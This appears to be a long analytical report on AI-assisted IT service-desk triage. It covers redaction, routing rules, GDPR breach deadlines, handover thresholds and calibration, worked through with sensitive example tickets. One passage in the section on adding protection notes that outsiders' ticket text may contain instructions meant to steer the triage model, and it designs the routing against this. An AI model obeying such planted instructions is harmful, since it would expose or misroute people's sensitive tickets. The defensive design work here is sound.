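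The training took only 460 labelled tickets, so a desk can get this benefit without handing over its entire archive. It could also replace the real sensitive tickets with ones invented by staff, since a model that never saw such a ticket in training may be poor at recognising one. A small training set also makes deletion easier. A desk cannot simply remove Ruth's ticket from a trained model, but it can delete the ticket from the set and retrain the model.

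Deleting a ticket therefore means deleting its attachments, its index entry, any logged text and the copies held by suppliers, and letting old backups expire. TickIt drops closed tickets from the pool it searches for duplicates, which is sensible but does not delete them elsewhere. The desk also has to revoke access that nobody uses any more. In June 2026 an intruder took contact, sales and support information belonging to customers of the software company Klue from linked platforms such as Salesforce. The intruder's credential dated from a limited pilot in 2022, according to BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*. Companies are now running many pilots of AI agents, and someone needs to switch off each pilot's access when it ends.

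### How redaction works and what it misses

Redaction software finds structured identifiers by searching for patterns. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain, a payment card number has a fixed range of lengths and a check digit, and one common type of Amazon cloud key begins with the letters AKIA.

Passwords and tokens often have no fixed pattern, so some tools look for strings that seem random. They calculate each string's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the string. A random token of 40 letters and digits usually scores above 4.5 bits. The password "Summer2026" scores only 2.9, less than the word "background", which scores 3.3 because its ten letters are all different. A threshold low enough to catch the password would also remove much of the ticket.

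Removing names requires entity recognition, in which a language model judges from the surrounding words whether a word refers to a person, a place or an organisation. It should recognise "mark" as a name in "Mark in IT mentioned something" and as a verb in "please mark this as urgent". It is more likely to miss the name in "can mark help", because the capital letter is missing. It may also remove too much. Jenkins is a surname but also a program that software developers use, and without that word the triage model may be unable to choose the right team.

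Some details, like Elena's remark about her sister, identify a person without including a name or number. For example, "the only woman on the night shift" identifies someone to all her colleagues. A tool that processes only text will also miss everything in a screenshot.

After the Drift theft, Cloudflare built its own scanner, which combined pattern matching with entropy checks, and found the 104 tokens. The scanner's recall is unknown because nobody knows how many secrets it missed. Given that uncertainty, Cloudflare was right to tell customers to treat anything they had ever shared in a support case as compromised.

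To measure recall, a desk needs people to mark every identifier in a set of its own tickets so that it can compare the software's results with theirs. It should measure recall separately for each type of data. Suppose the set contains 900 email addresses and phone numbers, of which the software finds 99%, and 100 names, of which it finds 70%. Overall recall is (891 + 70) / 1,000, or 96%, although 30 of the 100 names remain.

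Redaction software that finds 95% of names would still miss 1,500 a month if the hypothetical desk's 10,000 monthly tickets contained three names each. If the errors were independent, about 14% of the tickets (1 − 0.95³) would still contain at least one name. Redaction makes a leak less harmful, but the desk cannot treat the redacted text as anonymous.

### When redaction hides a sensitive ticket

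Redaction can also fail by working well. The argument has four steps:

1. The model should see no more personal data than its task needs.
2. In many sensitive tickets, personal details are the only sign that the ticket is sensitive.
3. Redaction removes personal details before the model reads the ticket.
4. Redaction can therefore make the model treat a sensitive ticket as routine.

Thorough redaction would remove "sick leave", the date and "screen reader" from Ruth's ticket, so the model would read: "I'm back from [REMOVED] on [REMOVED]. Could you install [REMOVED] on my laptop before then?" This looks like an ordinary software request without a deadline. The model would probably send it to the general software queue at low priority, where a technician would have to restore the text to learn what to install. People outside a small group would then learn about Ruth's condition despite the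 redaction, and she might return to a laptop she cannot use.

If the software removed only Ruth's name and the date, the model could still recognise a request for assistive technology. But it would also receive a detail about her health, and her employer could easily work out whose it was.

The second premise does not hold for every sensitive ticket. The request to remove Daniel's access looks routine with or without his name, so redaction loses nothing there. In Elena's complaint, "[NAME] in IT" still suggests that someone in IT may be reading her mail, but the model can no longer check whether that person works the queue. A local program could compare the names with the queue's members before redaction.

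If recognising sensitive tickets is part of the model's task, Article 5(1)(c) can plausibly be read as allowing the details it needs for that, because they are necessary and a text without them would not be adequate. But details that the desk may lawfully send can still leak. The legal argument also covers only the check for sensitive tickets, so it doesn't justify giving the same details to a program that chooses between the network team and the printer team.

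Redaction could make the filter miss many more sensitive tickets, and more thorough redaction would make it miss more. Suppose that 40 of the desk's 100 sensitive tickets are recognisable only from details that redaction would remove, and that the filter catches 90% of the tickets it can recognise. On the full text it catches 90. If redaction removes those details from 32 of the 40 tickets, 68 remain recognisable and the filter catches about 61. If better software removes them from 38, 62 remain recognisable and the filter catches about 56.

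### Three remedies

A desk can reduce the conflict by replacing a detail with its type. Ruth's ticket would read: "I'm back from [HEALTH] on [DATE]. Could you install [ASSISTIVE SOFTWARE] on my laptop before then?" The model does not receive her condition but can still detect that the ticket needs care. In the same example, if the desk flagged every ticket with such a placeholder, it would catch the 32 tickets that redaction had labelled and about 61 of the others, for a total of about 93, slightly more than with the full text.

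This result assumes that the software assigns the right type. If it labels the screen reader [PRODUCT] and overlooks "sick leave", only the remaining words can prompt a flag. Placeholders also produce false alarms, because the ticket from the employee who wants to keep a loan laptop while at home with a cold gets the [HEALTH] label too. If 300 routine tickets a month mention health in passing, reviewing them at three minutes each takes 15 hours. The label also reveals health information when it appears next to a name, so the desk should send the model a code instead of Ruth's name.

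Another remedy is for the company to check the full text on its own machines first. It keeps flagged tickets there for a person to read and sends only redacted versions of the rest to an outside model. ByteDance's researchers also restricted where tickets could go because they contained customers' private information. The only commercial models they tested were from ByteDance's own Doubao family, hosted on its own cloud platform, and they ran freely available models on a local machine.

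The results suggest that a local check can be good enough, depending on the model. With similar tickets as examples, Doubao reached a recall of 89.2% and the largest Llama model 88.5%. A much smaller Llama model reached 81.3%, and the smallest Qwen model only 49.1%, although the researchers had not adapted their instructions to Qwen. An older, simpler method that feeds embeddings to a small neural network reached 85.6%. These figures come from the same 160 tickets, whose categories included system failures and complaints but not illness or dismissal. A desk would therefore have to test a local model on its own sensitive tickets before relying on it.

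A local check still processes personal data, so the desk must limit who can read its results and how long it keeps them. The main advantage is that the full text reaches fewer systems and no additional company. However, if the check misses a sensitive ticket, the ticket enters the ordinary process without the details that showed it was sensitive, and the outside model is then unlikely to flag it. This is the main weakness of a local check.

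Neither remedy helps with Daniel's ticket, because it contains nothing to detect. But the department head knows that it concerns a dismissal, and a private channel would let her send the request straight to a restricted queue without any model reading it. The form could ask only how to reach the reporter, by when, and what the desk should do. It should not require a reason, because that would collect the details the channel is meant to protect.

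Some people who need a private channel will not use it. The woman with the slow laptop did not know that her ex-husband's programs mattered until a technician asked about them. Elena may doubt that a "private" form keeps out someone who administers the mail system, so the form should name the people who will read her message.

The channel can still add a good deal to a local check. Suppose that 40 of the 100 sensitive reporters choose it and the check catches 85% of the other 60. Together they catch 91, compared with 85 for the check alone. The gain could be larger if people like the department head choose the channel, since the check would miss most of their tickets. It could disappear if the channel is slow, because a reporter who waits two days for an answer there, when the ordinary form takes two hours, will probably use the ordinary form next time.

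## Routing rules and the cost of a wrong route

A reporter who uses the private channel chooses where the ticket goes. For every other ticket, the desk must choose a queue, using routing rules, a learned classifier or both. A routing rule is a fixed instruction that people write, such as "if someone reports a lost device, send the ticket to the security team". A learned classifier is a program that estimates the right team from patterns in thousands of old tickets.

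### What rules and classifiers catch

Rules work best on recorded facts, such as which form the reporter used, whose account the ticket concerns or which action the reporter picked from a menu. They work from the first day, even for a kind of ticket the desk has never received. Rules that search for words are much weaker. The keyword filter missed both Daniel's dismissal and Elena's complaint. A classifier handles free wording better. If its training tickets include complaints about snooping, it may recognise "he knows things he shouldn't" as a complaint of the same kind.

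A faulty rule fails in the same way every time, so someone who notices the fault can find the other affected tickets and correct the rule. A classifier's errors are harder to predict. Liu and colleagues examined the mistakes of TickIt, ByteDance's escalation system, and found that customers who exaggerated a problem could trigger needless escalations, while the system could overlook a serious problem if it was described blandly. Elena writes cautiously ("someone seems to be reading my email"), so a classifier could miss how serious her ticket is.

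Rules are also easier to inspect than a classifier. Someone from the personnel office can read a list of rules and ask why harassment is missing, but she would have to run test tickets through a classifier to find out how it handles harassment complaints.

TickIt's model writes out its reasoning before it names a category, and Liu and colleagues expect support staff to trust results more when they can follow the steps. But that reasoning is weak evidence of how the model decides. Where staff had rejected a category, the researchers gave the model the right one, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on the result. Recall was 91.2%, compared with 85.1% when the model was trained only on tickets it had classified correctly. This method also trained the model to justify an answer it was given, so its reasoning may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

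### A system that uses both

IBM's dispatch system, which Mandal and colleagues described in 2018, combines rules with classifiers. By 2020 it ran at six service providers and assigned nearly 100,000 emails a month. About a fifth of the teams typically received more than 90% of the tickets, so the developers built separate classifiers for teams that received many tickets and teams that received few.

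The classifier for frequent teams combines two standard methods, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The rare teams have too few old tickets for this, so their classifier learns from pairs of tickets. It turns each ticket into a list of numbers, h, and compares two tickets a and b:

similarity = exp(−Σ |hₐ − h_b|)

The result is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as the differences grow. For training, the developers label a pair of tickets 1 if both belonged to the same team and 0 otherwise. A team with only five old tickets still provides ten matching pairs and many non-matching ones. A new ticket goes to the team whose old ticket it most resembles.

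On three datasets, this method chose the right rare team for 76%, 67% and 73% of tickets, compared with 68%, 33% and 64% for a support vector machine. (In the second dataset, all five methods tested scored close to multiples of one ninth, so the test may have contained very few tickets.) The whole system's accuracy on the same datasets was higher, at 93%, 89% and 92%. This difference matters for sensitive tickets, because the people who handle misconduct or data protection receive few tickets and would count as rare teams.

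The third component is a rule engine, which handles teams that management has renamed or merged, rare teams, and teams whose tickets look alike. To find candidate rules, the developers take the tickets of two teams that the classifier confuses and use a program to find words that separate them. The program measures how mixed a group of tickets is by its Gini impurity, G = 1 − Σ p², where p is each team's share of the group.

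In one example, the program starts with 100 tickets from each of two teams, so the impurity is G = 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Twenty tickets contain "order" but not "postpaid", and 19 of them belong to the same team, which gives an impurity of 0.095. Excluding tickets that contain "mobile" leaves 11, all from that team, and reduces the impurity to 0. The resulting rule, which anyone can read, sends tickets with "order" but neither "postpaid" nor "mobile" to that team.

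Staff who know the teams spend about two hours a week checking candidate routing rules. This check is necessary because many candidates are wrong: for one team, only 5 of 11 were valid. Those five were the three rules that experts had already found and two that they had missed.

For each new email, the system tries the frequent teams first and turns to the rare ones if its confidence is low. The rule engine always runs next, and a matching rule overrides the classifier even when its confidence is high. If no rule matches and confidence is still low, a person assigns the ticket. Across the six providers, the system assigned between 93% and 98% of emails itself. The largest provider received 50,000 emails a month. The system assigned 95.5% of these with 92.1% accuracy, which works out to about 3,800 wrong routes a month.

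These figures depend on what counts as a correct route. The developers count a route as correct if the team the system chose was the one that finally resolved the ticket. This is sensible for printer faults, but if the system sent Elena's complaint to Mark's team and Mark marked it resolved, that route would also count as correct.

### An order of precedence

When two of its rules match, IBM's engine applies the more specific one first to reduce false matches. A service desk that wants to protect sensitive tickets should instead start with the conditions that would be most harmful to miss.

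| Order | Rule | Condition | Where the ticket goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private channel | The reporter used the private form | The restricted queue named on the form |
| 2 | Conflict of interest | The ticket concerns someone who can read the intended queue | A restricted queue that this person cannot read |
| 3 | Mandatory class | The ticket belongs to a listed class, such as removing a person's access or a suspected breach | The queue for that class |
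| 4 | Model flag | The model considers the ticket possibly sensitive | A restricted queue, where a person decides |
| 5 | Normal routing | The model chooses a team with enough confidence | That team's queue |
| 6 | Default queue | Nothing above applies | A small queue that people read every day |

The first matching rule chooses the queue. The desk has to check that queue for conflicts before anyone on it receives the ticket, whichever rule matched, because a reporter may use the private form to complain about one of the people who read its submissions.

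A ticket can match two mandatory classes, as Elena's complaint may. Such a ticket should go to the queue with fewer readers, and one of them can then bring in a security engineer who has no connection with Mark. Sending it to both queues would be faster, but the complaint could then reach Mark from either one.

The default queue needs a small group of readers and a deadline for the first reading. It is easy to neglect because few tickets should reach it, but those are the tickets nobody foresaw, so some will be sensitive.

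### Adding protection but never removing it

The order above rests on a principle: the model may add protection to a ticket but never remove it. Let r be 1 if a rule requires restricted handling and 0 if none does, and let m be 1 if the model flags the ticket. Then:

protected = max(r, m)

The model can therefore restrict a ticket that the rules would let through, but it cannot release one that a rule has restricted. Ticket text comes from outsiders and may contain instructions meant to steer the model, but under this principle those instructions cannot remove a rule's restriction.

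Suppose the model on the hypothetical desk catches 90 of the 100 sensitive tickets a month and wrongly flags 495 routine ones. Rules catch only 40 sensitive tickets, including 6 that the model misses. The desk protects 90 sensitive tickets if the model can override the rules, and 96 if either can restrict a ticket.

The extra protection means more reviews, because the model cannot clear the rules' false alarms. If the rules flag 150 routine tickets, 45 of which the model flags too, the number of routine tickets reviewed rises from 495 to 600. At three minutes each, the 105 additional reviews take just over five hours a month, or a little under an hour for each additional sensitive ticket. That seems worthwhile if the six additional sensitive tickets include a complaint like Elena's. If a rule produces too many false alarms, a person should change it, checking the old tickets to see what the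 change would have let through.

Liu and colleagues combined two models in the same way. From November 2024 they ran the original version of TickIt alongside a retrained one and escalated a ticket if either version flagged it.

A ticket that the desk has restricted should also stay restricted until a person lifts the restriction, even if a later message looks harmless. Otherwise, Elena could lose her protection by adding that her mailbox is nearly full.

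A more serious objection is that keeping tickets from curious colleagues can delay the response. If only two people can read a restricted queue and both are on holiday, the security team may not see a report of an intrusion until one of them returns. Each restricted queue therefore needs a deputy, and an alarm that reaches someone else if nobody has opened a ticket in time. The alarm doesn't have to reveal what the ticket is about.

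### The three tickets in the table

If Daniel's department head uses the private form, the first rule determines the route. If she uses the ordinary form and picks "remove access" from a menu, the mandatory class rule sends her request to a restricted queue. That rule applies whether Daniel is resigning or being dismissed, so it doesn't matter that the text leaves this out. The rule also restricts every ordinary departure, but this adds little work if the people who read that queue also handle the requests, because they would have had to open the tickets anyway.

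If she sends an email instead, there is no menu choice, so the desk depends on the model to recognise what she wants. The desk can reduce this risk by refusing to remove anyone's access because of an email and replying with a link to the form. In every case, someone has to schedule the removal for Friday at 4 p.m.

The conflict rule would not help Daniel, because the risk comes from his friend in the ordinary queue and no list records friendships. Only keeping the number of readers small reduces that risk.

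Elena's ticket triggers the conflict rule. A local program finds "Mark in IT", compares the name with the members of the email queue and sends the complaint to a restricted queue outside his team. A ticket saying "Mark fixed my mailbox yesterday, but it's broken again" would also match, and a person would release it after a few seconds. If Elena leaves out the name, the program finds no match. The model must then detect the accusation of snooping before a rule can exclude everyone who administers the system involved.

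Elena may not be protected even if her ticket is routed correctly. Service desk software commonly sends an email when a ticket arrives or changes, and Mark administers the mail system. If the email quotes her complaint, he could read it without opening the queue. For restricted tickets, the notification should contain only a ticket number, and whoever handles the complaint should phone Elena or see her in person.

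Ruth asks for a screen reader. If the desk keeps a list of assistive programs and treats requests for them as a mandatory class, her ticket goes to the few people who install them, whether or not she mentions sick leave. If she asks instead for "something that reads my emails to me", the list may not match, and the model has to flag the request. Without the list or a flag from the model, her request for a screen reader could go to the team that repairs monitors because it contains the word "screen".

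### What TickIt's results say about model flags

The model flag has to catch the sensitive tickets that the rules miss, so a desk needs to know how many of them the flag finds. TickIt's results show how difficult this is to measure. TickIt sorts tickets into categories such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss, and alerts the people responsible for each category. All other tickets go into "Others" and need no escalation.

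TickIt processed 20,066 tickets from August to December 2024 and escalated 2,012 of them, or 10%. Staff could use buttons in each alert to vote on whether the escalation was right. They voted on 472 tickets, and about 81% of this feedback was favourable. The other 1,540 escalations received no vote, and the staff who voted may not be typical.

On the 160 test tickets, which were those with votes from November and December, the retrained model had a precision of 0.818 and a recall of 0.912. Liu and colleagues combine the two in the F1 score, which is high only if both are:

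F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.862

The paper does not report what share of the 160 tickets deserved escalation. If it was 81%, as in the feedback overall, a program that escalated all 160 would have had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score would have been 0.895, higher than the trained model's.

Under the same assumption, roughly 130 of the 160 tickets deserved escalation. The model would have caught about 119 of them, but it would also have escalated about 26 of the 30 that did not deserve it. Compared with the program that escalates everything, it would have spared staff about four needless alerts and missed about eleven problems. The model would have beaten that program if fewer than 76% of the test tickets had deserved escalation.

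In production, TickIt still left 90% of tickets alone, whereas escalating everything would have sent staff ten times as many alerts. But the test left out the 18,054 tickets that TickIt never escalated, and some of them may have needed it. Suppose the favourable share holds for all 2,012 escalations, so that about 1,630 were correct. If 1% of the remaining tickets also deserved escalation, TickIt missed 181 and its recall was 90%. If 5% did, it missed 903 and its recall was 64%. Only a check of tickets that TickIt did not escalate could show how many it missed.

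Liu and colleagues also report that problems took 39% less time to repair when TickIt escalated them than when people did. The two groups may have contained different kinds of problems, so the software may not explain the whole difference. They also estimate that TickIt saves ten person-days of reading a day. But at their assumed one minute per ticket, reviewing the roughly 131 tickets TickIt handled each day would take little more than two hours. The estimate is plausible only if a person would otherwise reread each ticket after every message, which would take about 71 hours a day, or nine working days.

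### Delay, exposure and who reads a misrouted ticket

A wrong route can delay a ticket and expose its contents to a technician who should not see them. The desk can make up some of the delay by putting the ticket at the top of the right queue, but Ruth will still have lost a week of work. The exposure cannot be undone once the technician has read the ticket.

The harm from exposing personal data depends heavily on who sees it. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection regulators, gives the example of a name and address. Disclosing them usually does little damage, but the consequences could be very severe if they belong to an adoptive parent and reach the child's birth parent.

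Routing accuracy does not measure how many people read sensitive tickets that were not meant for them. Neither IBM's developers nor Liu and colleagues counted them. Suppose each attempt to route a sensitive ticket succeeds 70% of the time, roughly IBM's result for rare teams before the rules. Of 100 such tickets, 30 go to a wrong queue, 9 of those go to a second wrong queue, about 3 go to a third, and so on, for a total of about 43 wrong stops. With 12 readers per queue, that gives more than 500 opportunities for someone to read a ticket not meant for them. Real chains could well be longer, since the wording that caused the first error will probably cause another.

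Moving the ticket does not undo these stops. If Ruth's request reaches the monitor repair team at 9:00 and someone moves it at 9:20, copies may remain in several places:

- **Notifications.** Each member of the team may have received an email with her text, and the first lines may have appeared on locked phones.
- **Watchers.** People who follow a ticket or a queue may keep receiving updates after the ticket has moved.
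- **Search.** The index may still return her words to people who can no longer open the ticket.
- **AI summaries.** A daily digest or a list of similar tickets may repeat the request in new words, which a search for the original text would not find.

TickIt's alerts include a generated summary of the problem so that staff can learn what a ticket is about without opening it. When TickIt links several tickets to the same fault, it also rewrites the summary to cover what they have in common. This saves work when the tickets report a server failure, but if they are complaints from two employees about the same manager, it could mix one employee's account into the other's ticket. A desk should therefore exclude restricted tickets from automatic merging.

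### The 72-hour rule and a missing name on a ticket

Delay matters most when a legal deadline is running, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting a personal data breach under Article 33 of the GDPR. Breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk are exempt. Deciding when the 72 hours begin is difficult.

According to the EDPB, an organisation is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first report, it may investigate briefly before the notification period starts. But it must begin investigating as soon as possible, and if it does not act on a warning in time, it may be found to have broken its duty to notify.

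In the earlier example of the lost laptop, the hardware team first read Friday evening's report on Monday morning, 63 hours later. If the company became aware when its service desk received the report, nine hours remain. If it became aware on Monday morning, it has until Thursday. The EDPB's example of a lost USB key with unencrypted personal data favours the earlier time, since there the organisation is aware once it realises that the key is gone. A lawyer could reply that nobody at the company except the employee had realised anything on Friday. (If the laptop was securely encrypted, the key is safe and the company has another copy of the data, it probably does not have to notify at all.)

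Twitter made the later-date argument in the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* and lost. The case involved a bug that made protected accounts public when Android users changed their email address, affecting at least 88,726 people in Europe. Twitter's Irish company was responsible for their data, and its American parent, Twitter Inc., processed the data on its behalf.

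| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | An outside contractor received a report of the bug |
| 29 December | The contractor sent Twitter Inc. its assessment |
| 2 January 2019 | Twitter Inc. began a security review |
| 3 January | Twitter Inc. judged that the bug might be a personal data breach |
| 4 January | Staff opened an incident ticket but did not add the data protection officer |
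| 7 January | The Irish company learned of the breach |
| 8 January | The Irish company notified the regulator |

The Data Protection Commission held that the company ought to have known of the breach by 3 January at the latest, which put the deadline for the notice on 6 January. The notice would have been on time if counted from 7 January. The Commission did not accept the winter holidays as a reason for the earlier delay. It fined the company $500,000, about €450,000, for the late notice and for poor records of the breach. Among other gaps, the main record omitted the cause of the delay.

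The data protection officer was missing from the ticket because staff had skipped a step in the procedure. A routing rule that adds the officer to every incident ticket would have removed that step. The company still had two days left on 4 January, so it might have met the deadline. The rule would not have shortened the four days that the contractor's assessment waited for review.

The decision also matters to companies that outsource their service desk. The EDPB's guidelines say that a company is in principle aware of a breach once its contractor tells it. The Irish regulator refused to let the company's duty depend entirely on whether the contractor reports promptly. A contractor that sends a breach report to the wrong queue can therefore make its client late. The contract should require the contractor to warn the client immediately, and the contractor does not have to assess the risk first.

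The company can notify in phases and give approximate numbers before it knows everything, so it can still send a timely first notice when a ticket arrives with nine hours left.

For now, a desk should plan for 72 hours, because the longer deadline that the EU's member states want is not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position.

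### Recovering from a wrong route

The obvious response to a misrouted ticket is to move it, but the desk should restrict it first. Moving it can send another round of notifications, and the old queue may still have access while people discuss where it belongs. A reasonable order is:

1. Restrict the ticket to one or two people and stop all notifications about it.
2. Save the access log. If the ticket concerns an administrator, someone outside that person's team has to do this.
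3. Send the ticket to the right queue with its original time of arrival, so that it doesn't start again at the back.
4. Use the log, the notification list and the list of watchers to work out who has read the ticket or could have.
5. Delete the copies in mailboxes, search indexes and summaries, and ask the people who read the ticket not to pass it on.
6. Tell the reporter what happened, through a channel that is still safe.
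7. Decide whether the error was a personal data breach, and record the decision and the reasons.
8. Correct the rule or the list of queue members, then run old tickets through the new version.

The order of steps depends on the ticket. For a suspected intrusion, the first step is to get the report to the security team. If Mark has already opened Elena's complaint, the urgent task is to remove his access to the logs and to her mailbox before he can alter anything. Elena should hear about it the same day, because she may want to change how she deals with him. In Daniel's case, the desk should tell the department head, who can bring the meeting forward if the news has spread.

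A misrouted ticket can be a personal data breach. The GDPR's definition covers unauthorised access to personal data, and the EDPB includes incidents that arise from an organisation's own processing. If Ruth's ticket went to twelve technicians who had no permission to read it, the desk probably has to treat the error as a breach. The EDPB considers damage likely when a breach reveals health data, which supports notifying the regulator. The company must also tell Ruth if the risk to her is high, unless it acted quickly enough to make that risk unlikely to materialise.

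Whether a wrong route counts as a breach depends on what company policy treats as "unauthorised" access. If the policy lets all forty technicians read every ticket, a wrong route may break no access rule, and the desk will record fewer breaches than one with strict limits. A company that compares the two desks only on breach counts would reward the one that gives Ruth less protection.

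## When the model should hand a ticket to a person

Routing rules send some tickets to a person regardless of the model's output. For the rest, the help desk has to decide when the model should hand a ticket over instead of acting on it. The decision depends on how likely the ticket is to be sensitive, how much time a review would take, and how much harm would result from missing a sensitive ticket.

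### The handover rule

Let p be the probability that a ticket is sensitive, C_review the cost of a review, and C_miss the harm done when the desk treats a sensitive ticket as routine. Reviewers miss some sensitive tickets too, so let r now stand for the share they recognise.

If the model acts alone, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it hands the ticket over, the desk always pays for the review, and it suffers the harm only when the ticket is sensitive and the reviewer overlooks it:

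cost of handing over = C_review + p × (1 − r) × C_miss

Handing over is cheaper if this is less than p × C_miss, which is true when

p > C_review / (r × C_miss)

Suppose a review costs £2 (three minutes at £40 an hour), missing a sensitive ticket costs £2,000, and reviewers recognise 80% of sensitive tickets. A person should then review a ticket if the probability that it is sensitive is above 2 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 0.125%, or one in 800.

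On the hypothetical desk, 1% of all tickets are sensitive, which is eight times the threshold. If the model could not distinguish sensitive tickets from others, the desk should review every ticket. A model reduces the number of reviews only if it can identify large groups of tickets that are much less likely than average to be sensitive.

The threshold also depends on what the model would do without a review. If it only suggests a label, a person will read the ticket anyway, so a review prevents little harm and C_miss is small. If it would close the ticket, C_miss is much larger.

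### Where the costs are guesswork

The desk can measure C_review by timing its staff, though it should add an allowance for the reporter's wait. C_miss is much harder to estimate, and the threshold is inversely proportional to it. The threshold is 1.25% if a miss costs £200 and 0.0125% if it costs £20,000.

For access resets, the desk can look up what it cost to clean up after earlier account takeovers. It has no such record for Elena's complaint about Mark. A lawyer could estimate what the company would pay if she sued, but that estimate would leave out most of the harm to Elena.

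A rough estimate of what a miss would cost is often good enough. The easiest way to check is to calculate how much a miss would have to cost for a review to pay for itself. If one in 100,000 tickets like the accountant's VPN fault is sensitive, that figure is £250,000, so the model can go ahead without a review. If one in 20 requests to send a login code to a new number comes from an impostor, the figure is only £50, so a person should review those requests.

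A fixed rule should replace the calculation when the answer depends on a number that nobody can defend. This happens when the harm is permanent and cannot sensibly be given a value, or when a class is so rare that nobody can estimate p. A fixed rule should also apply where the law already settles who must handle the ticket. The mandatory classes in the routing table cover these cases. Another advantage of a fixed rule is that a manager who wants fewer reviews would have to abolish it openly, whereas they could always argue for a lower C_miss.

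### Two settings for the example desk

A desk can apply the handover rule by comparing groups of tickets, without knowing p for any single ticket. Suppose its filter has a stricter setting that catches more sensitive tickets but raises three times as many false alarms.

| Each month | 90% recall, 5% false alarms | 98% recall, 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive tickets flagged | 90 | 98 |
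| Routine tickets flagged | 495 | 1,485 |
| Reviews | 585 | 1,583 |
| Hours, at three minutes each | 29 | 79 |
| Sensitive tickets the filter misses | 10 | 2 |
| Sensitive tickets recognised after review | 72 | 78 |
| Cost of reviews and misses | about £57,000 | about £46,000 |

Raising recall to 98% adds 998 reviews. Eight of those tickets (0.8%) are sensitive, which is more than six times the threshold. The extra reviews cost £1,996 and prevent about £12,800 of harm if reviewers recognise 80% of the sensitive tickets.

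Reviewing every ticket would not be worth the extra cost. Of the 8,417 tickets that the stricter setting does not send for review, two (0.024%) are sensitive. Checking all 8,417 would cost £16,834 and prevent about £3,200 of harm.

This comparison assumes that r stays at 80%, but it may fall at the stricter setting. Only 6% of the tickets that reviewers open there are sensitive, compared with 15% at the looser setting, and people who find nothing in ticket after ticket may start to skim. If the longer queue pushed r below about 74.5%, the stricter setting would be worse than the looser one.

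A lower base rate makes the workload much harder to justify. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would include about one linked to a real attack, and a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 500 false alarms.

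### Why confidence thresholds measure the wrong thing

The usual advice is to let the model act when its confidence is high enough. *ITSM confidence scoring* (2026), a page by the service desk software maker EasyVista, gives the example of a model that applies a category without human review at 90% confidence. Anderson's *How to Automate Ticket Triage with AI (Without Breaking Everything)* describes a system that triages tickets on its own above 85%, sends its suggestions to an engineer for confirmation between 60% and 85%, and leaves tickets below 60% to people.

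These percentages measure the model's confidence that it has chosen the right category, priority or team, but the handover rule needs the probability that the ticket is sensitive. A model may be 99% confident, correctly, that the message "New phone. Please send my login code to this number" is an access request. If one in 50 such messages comes from an impostor, p is 2%, or 16 times the threshold. A vague but harmless ticket about a docking station may leave the model split between the hardware and network teams, with only 55% confidence. A desk that sends tickets to a person only when confidence is below 90% would hand over the docking station ticket and leave the possible impostor's request to the model.

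Having the model estimate the probability that a ticket is harmless would be better, but the usual thresholds would still be far too low. Letting the model act at 90% allows a risk of up to 10%, which is 80 times the 0.125% threshold in the example. Meeting that threshold would require a probability of at least 99.875%.

Anderson set his thresholds with 500 old tickets, adjusting them until more than 95% of the automatic decisions were correct. If 1% of those tickets were sensitive, a system could mishandle all five and still exceed 95%. He reports that over three months the system triaged 62% of tickets on its own and got 96% of those right. The 96% figure does not show how many of those tickets were sensitive.

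EasyVista's page also gives better advice than its 90% example. It recommends setting thresholds according to how serious an error would be, warns that a model can be confident and wrong, and says some actions should always require review.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies the advice about costs. In its main example, a correct route costs 0, triage by a person costs 1 and a wrong route costs 5. Handing tickets below 60% confidence to a person cut the average cost per ticket from 0.763 to 0.472 and wrong routes from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%. The system still routed 70.5% of tickets itself. This is good evidence that a threshold based on costs can work for ordinary routing. But the example gives every wrong route the same cost, and it gives a correct route no cost even if it sends Elena's complaint to Mark.

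At these prices, handing a ticket to a person should save money whenever the chance of a wrong route exceeds one in five, so the best threshold would be 80% if the confidence scores were accurate probabilities. The threshold chosen from the data was only 60%, probably because a score of 60% in that system did not mean a 60% chance of being right.

### Calibration and how to test it

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, of the tickets it gives a 2% chance of being sensitive, about 2% should be sensitive. To test this, the desk has people label a set of tickets as sensitive or not without seeing the model's probabilities. It then groups the tickets by probability and compares each group's average probability with the share that people labelled sensitive.

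Suppose people label a full month's 10,000 tickets:

| Model's average rating | Tickets | Sensitive tickets expected | Sensitive tickets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 24 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 16 |
| 15% | 500 | 75 | 60 |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the gap between rating and reality in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tickets:

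ECE = Σ (tickets in group / all tickets) × |share found − average rating|

Tickets rated 0.1% have a true rate of 0.3%, which is above the handover threshold, so the desk would wrongly leave 8,000 tickets to the model. The average error doesn't reveal this problem, because at 0.32 percentage points it looks excellent. A desk should therefore check the low-rated group separately.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, shows the same problem in real systems. Among the models it ranks, the one with the lowest overall expected calibration error (ECE) also missed the most harmful items. Another model had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on the harmless items it wrongly flagged.

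A model needs discrimination as well as calibration to be useful, meaning that it must rate sensitive tickets higher than routine ones. A model that rated every ticket at 1% would be perfectly calibrated on this desk, but it could not separate Elena's complaint from a printer fault. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and lower is better.

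Low probabilities are hard to test because the events are rare. Among 1,000 tickets that the model rates 0.1% likely to be sensitive, the desk expects to find one sensitive ticket. If the true rate were three times as high, the desk would still find none about 5% of the time.

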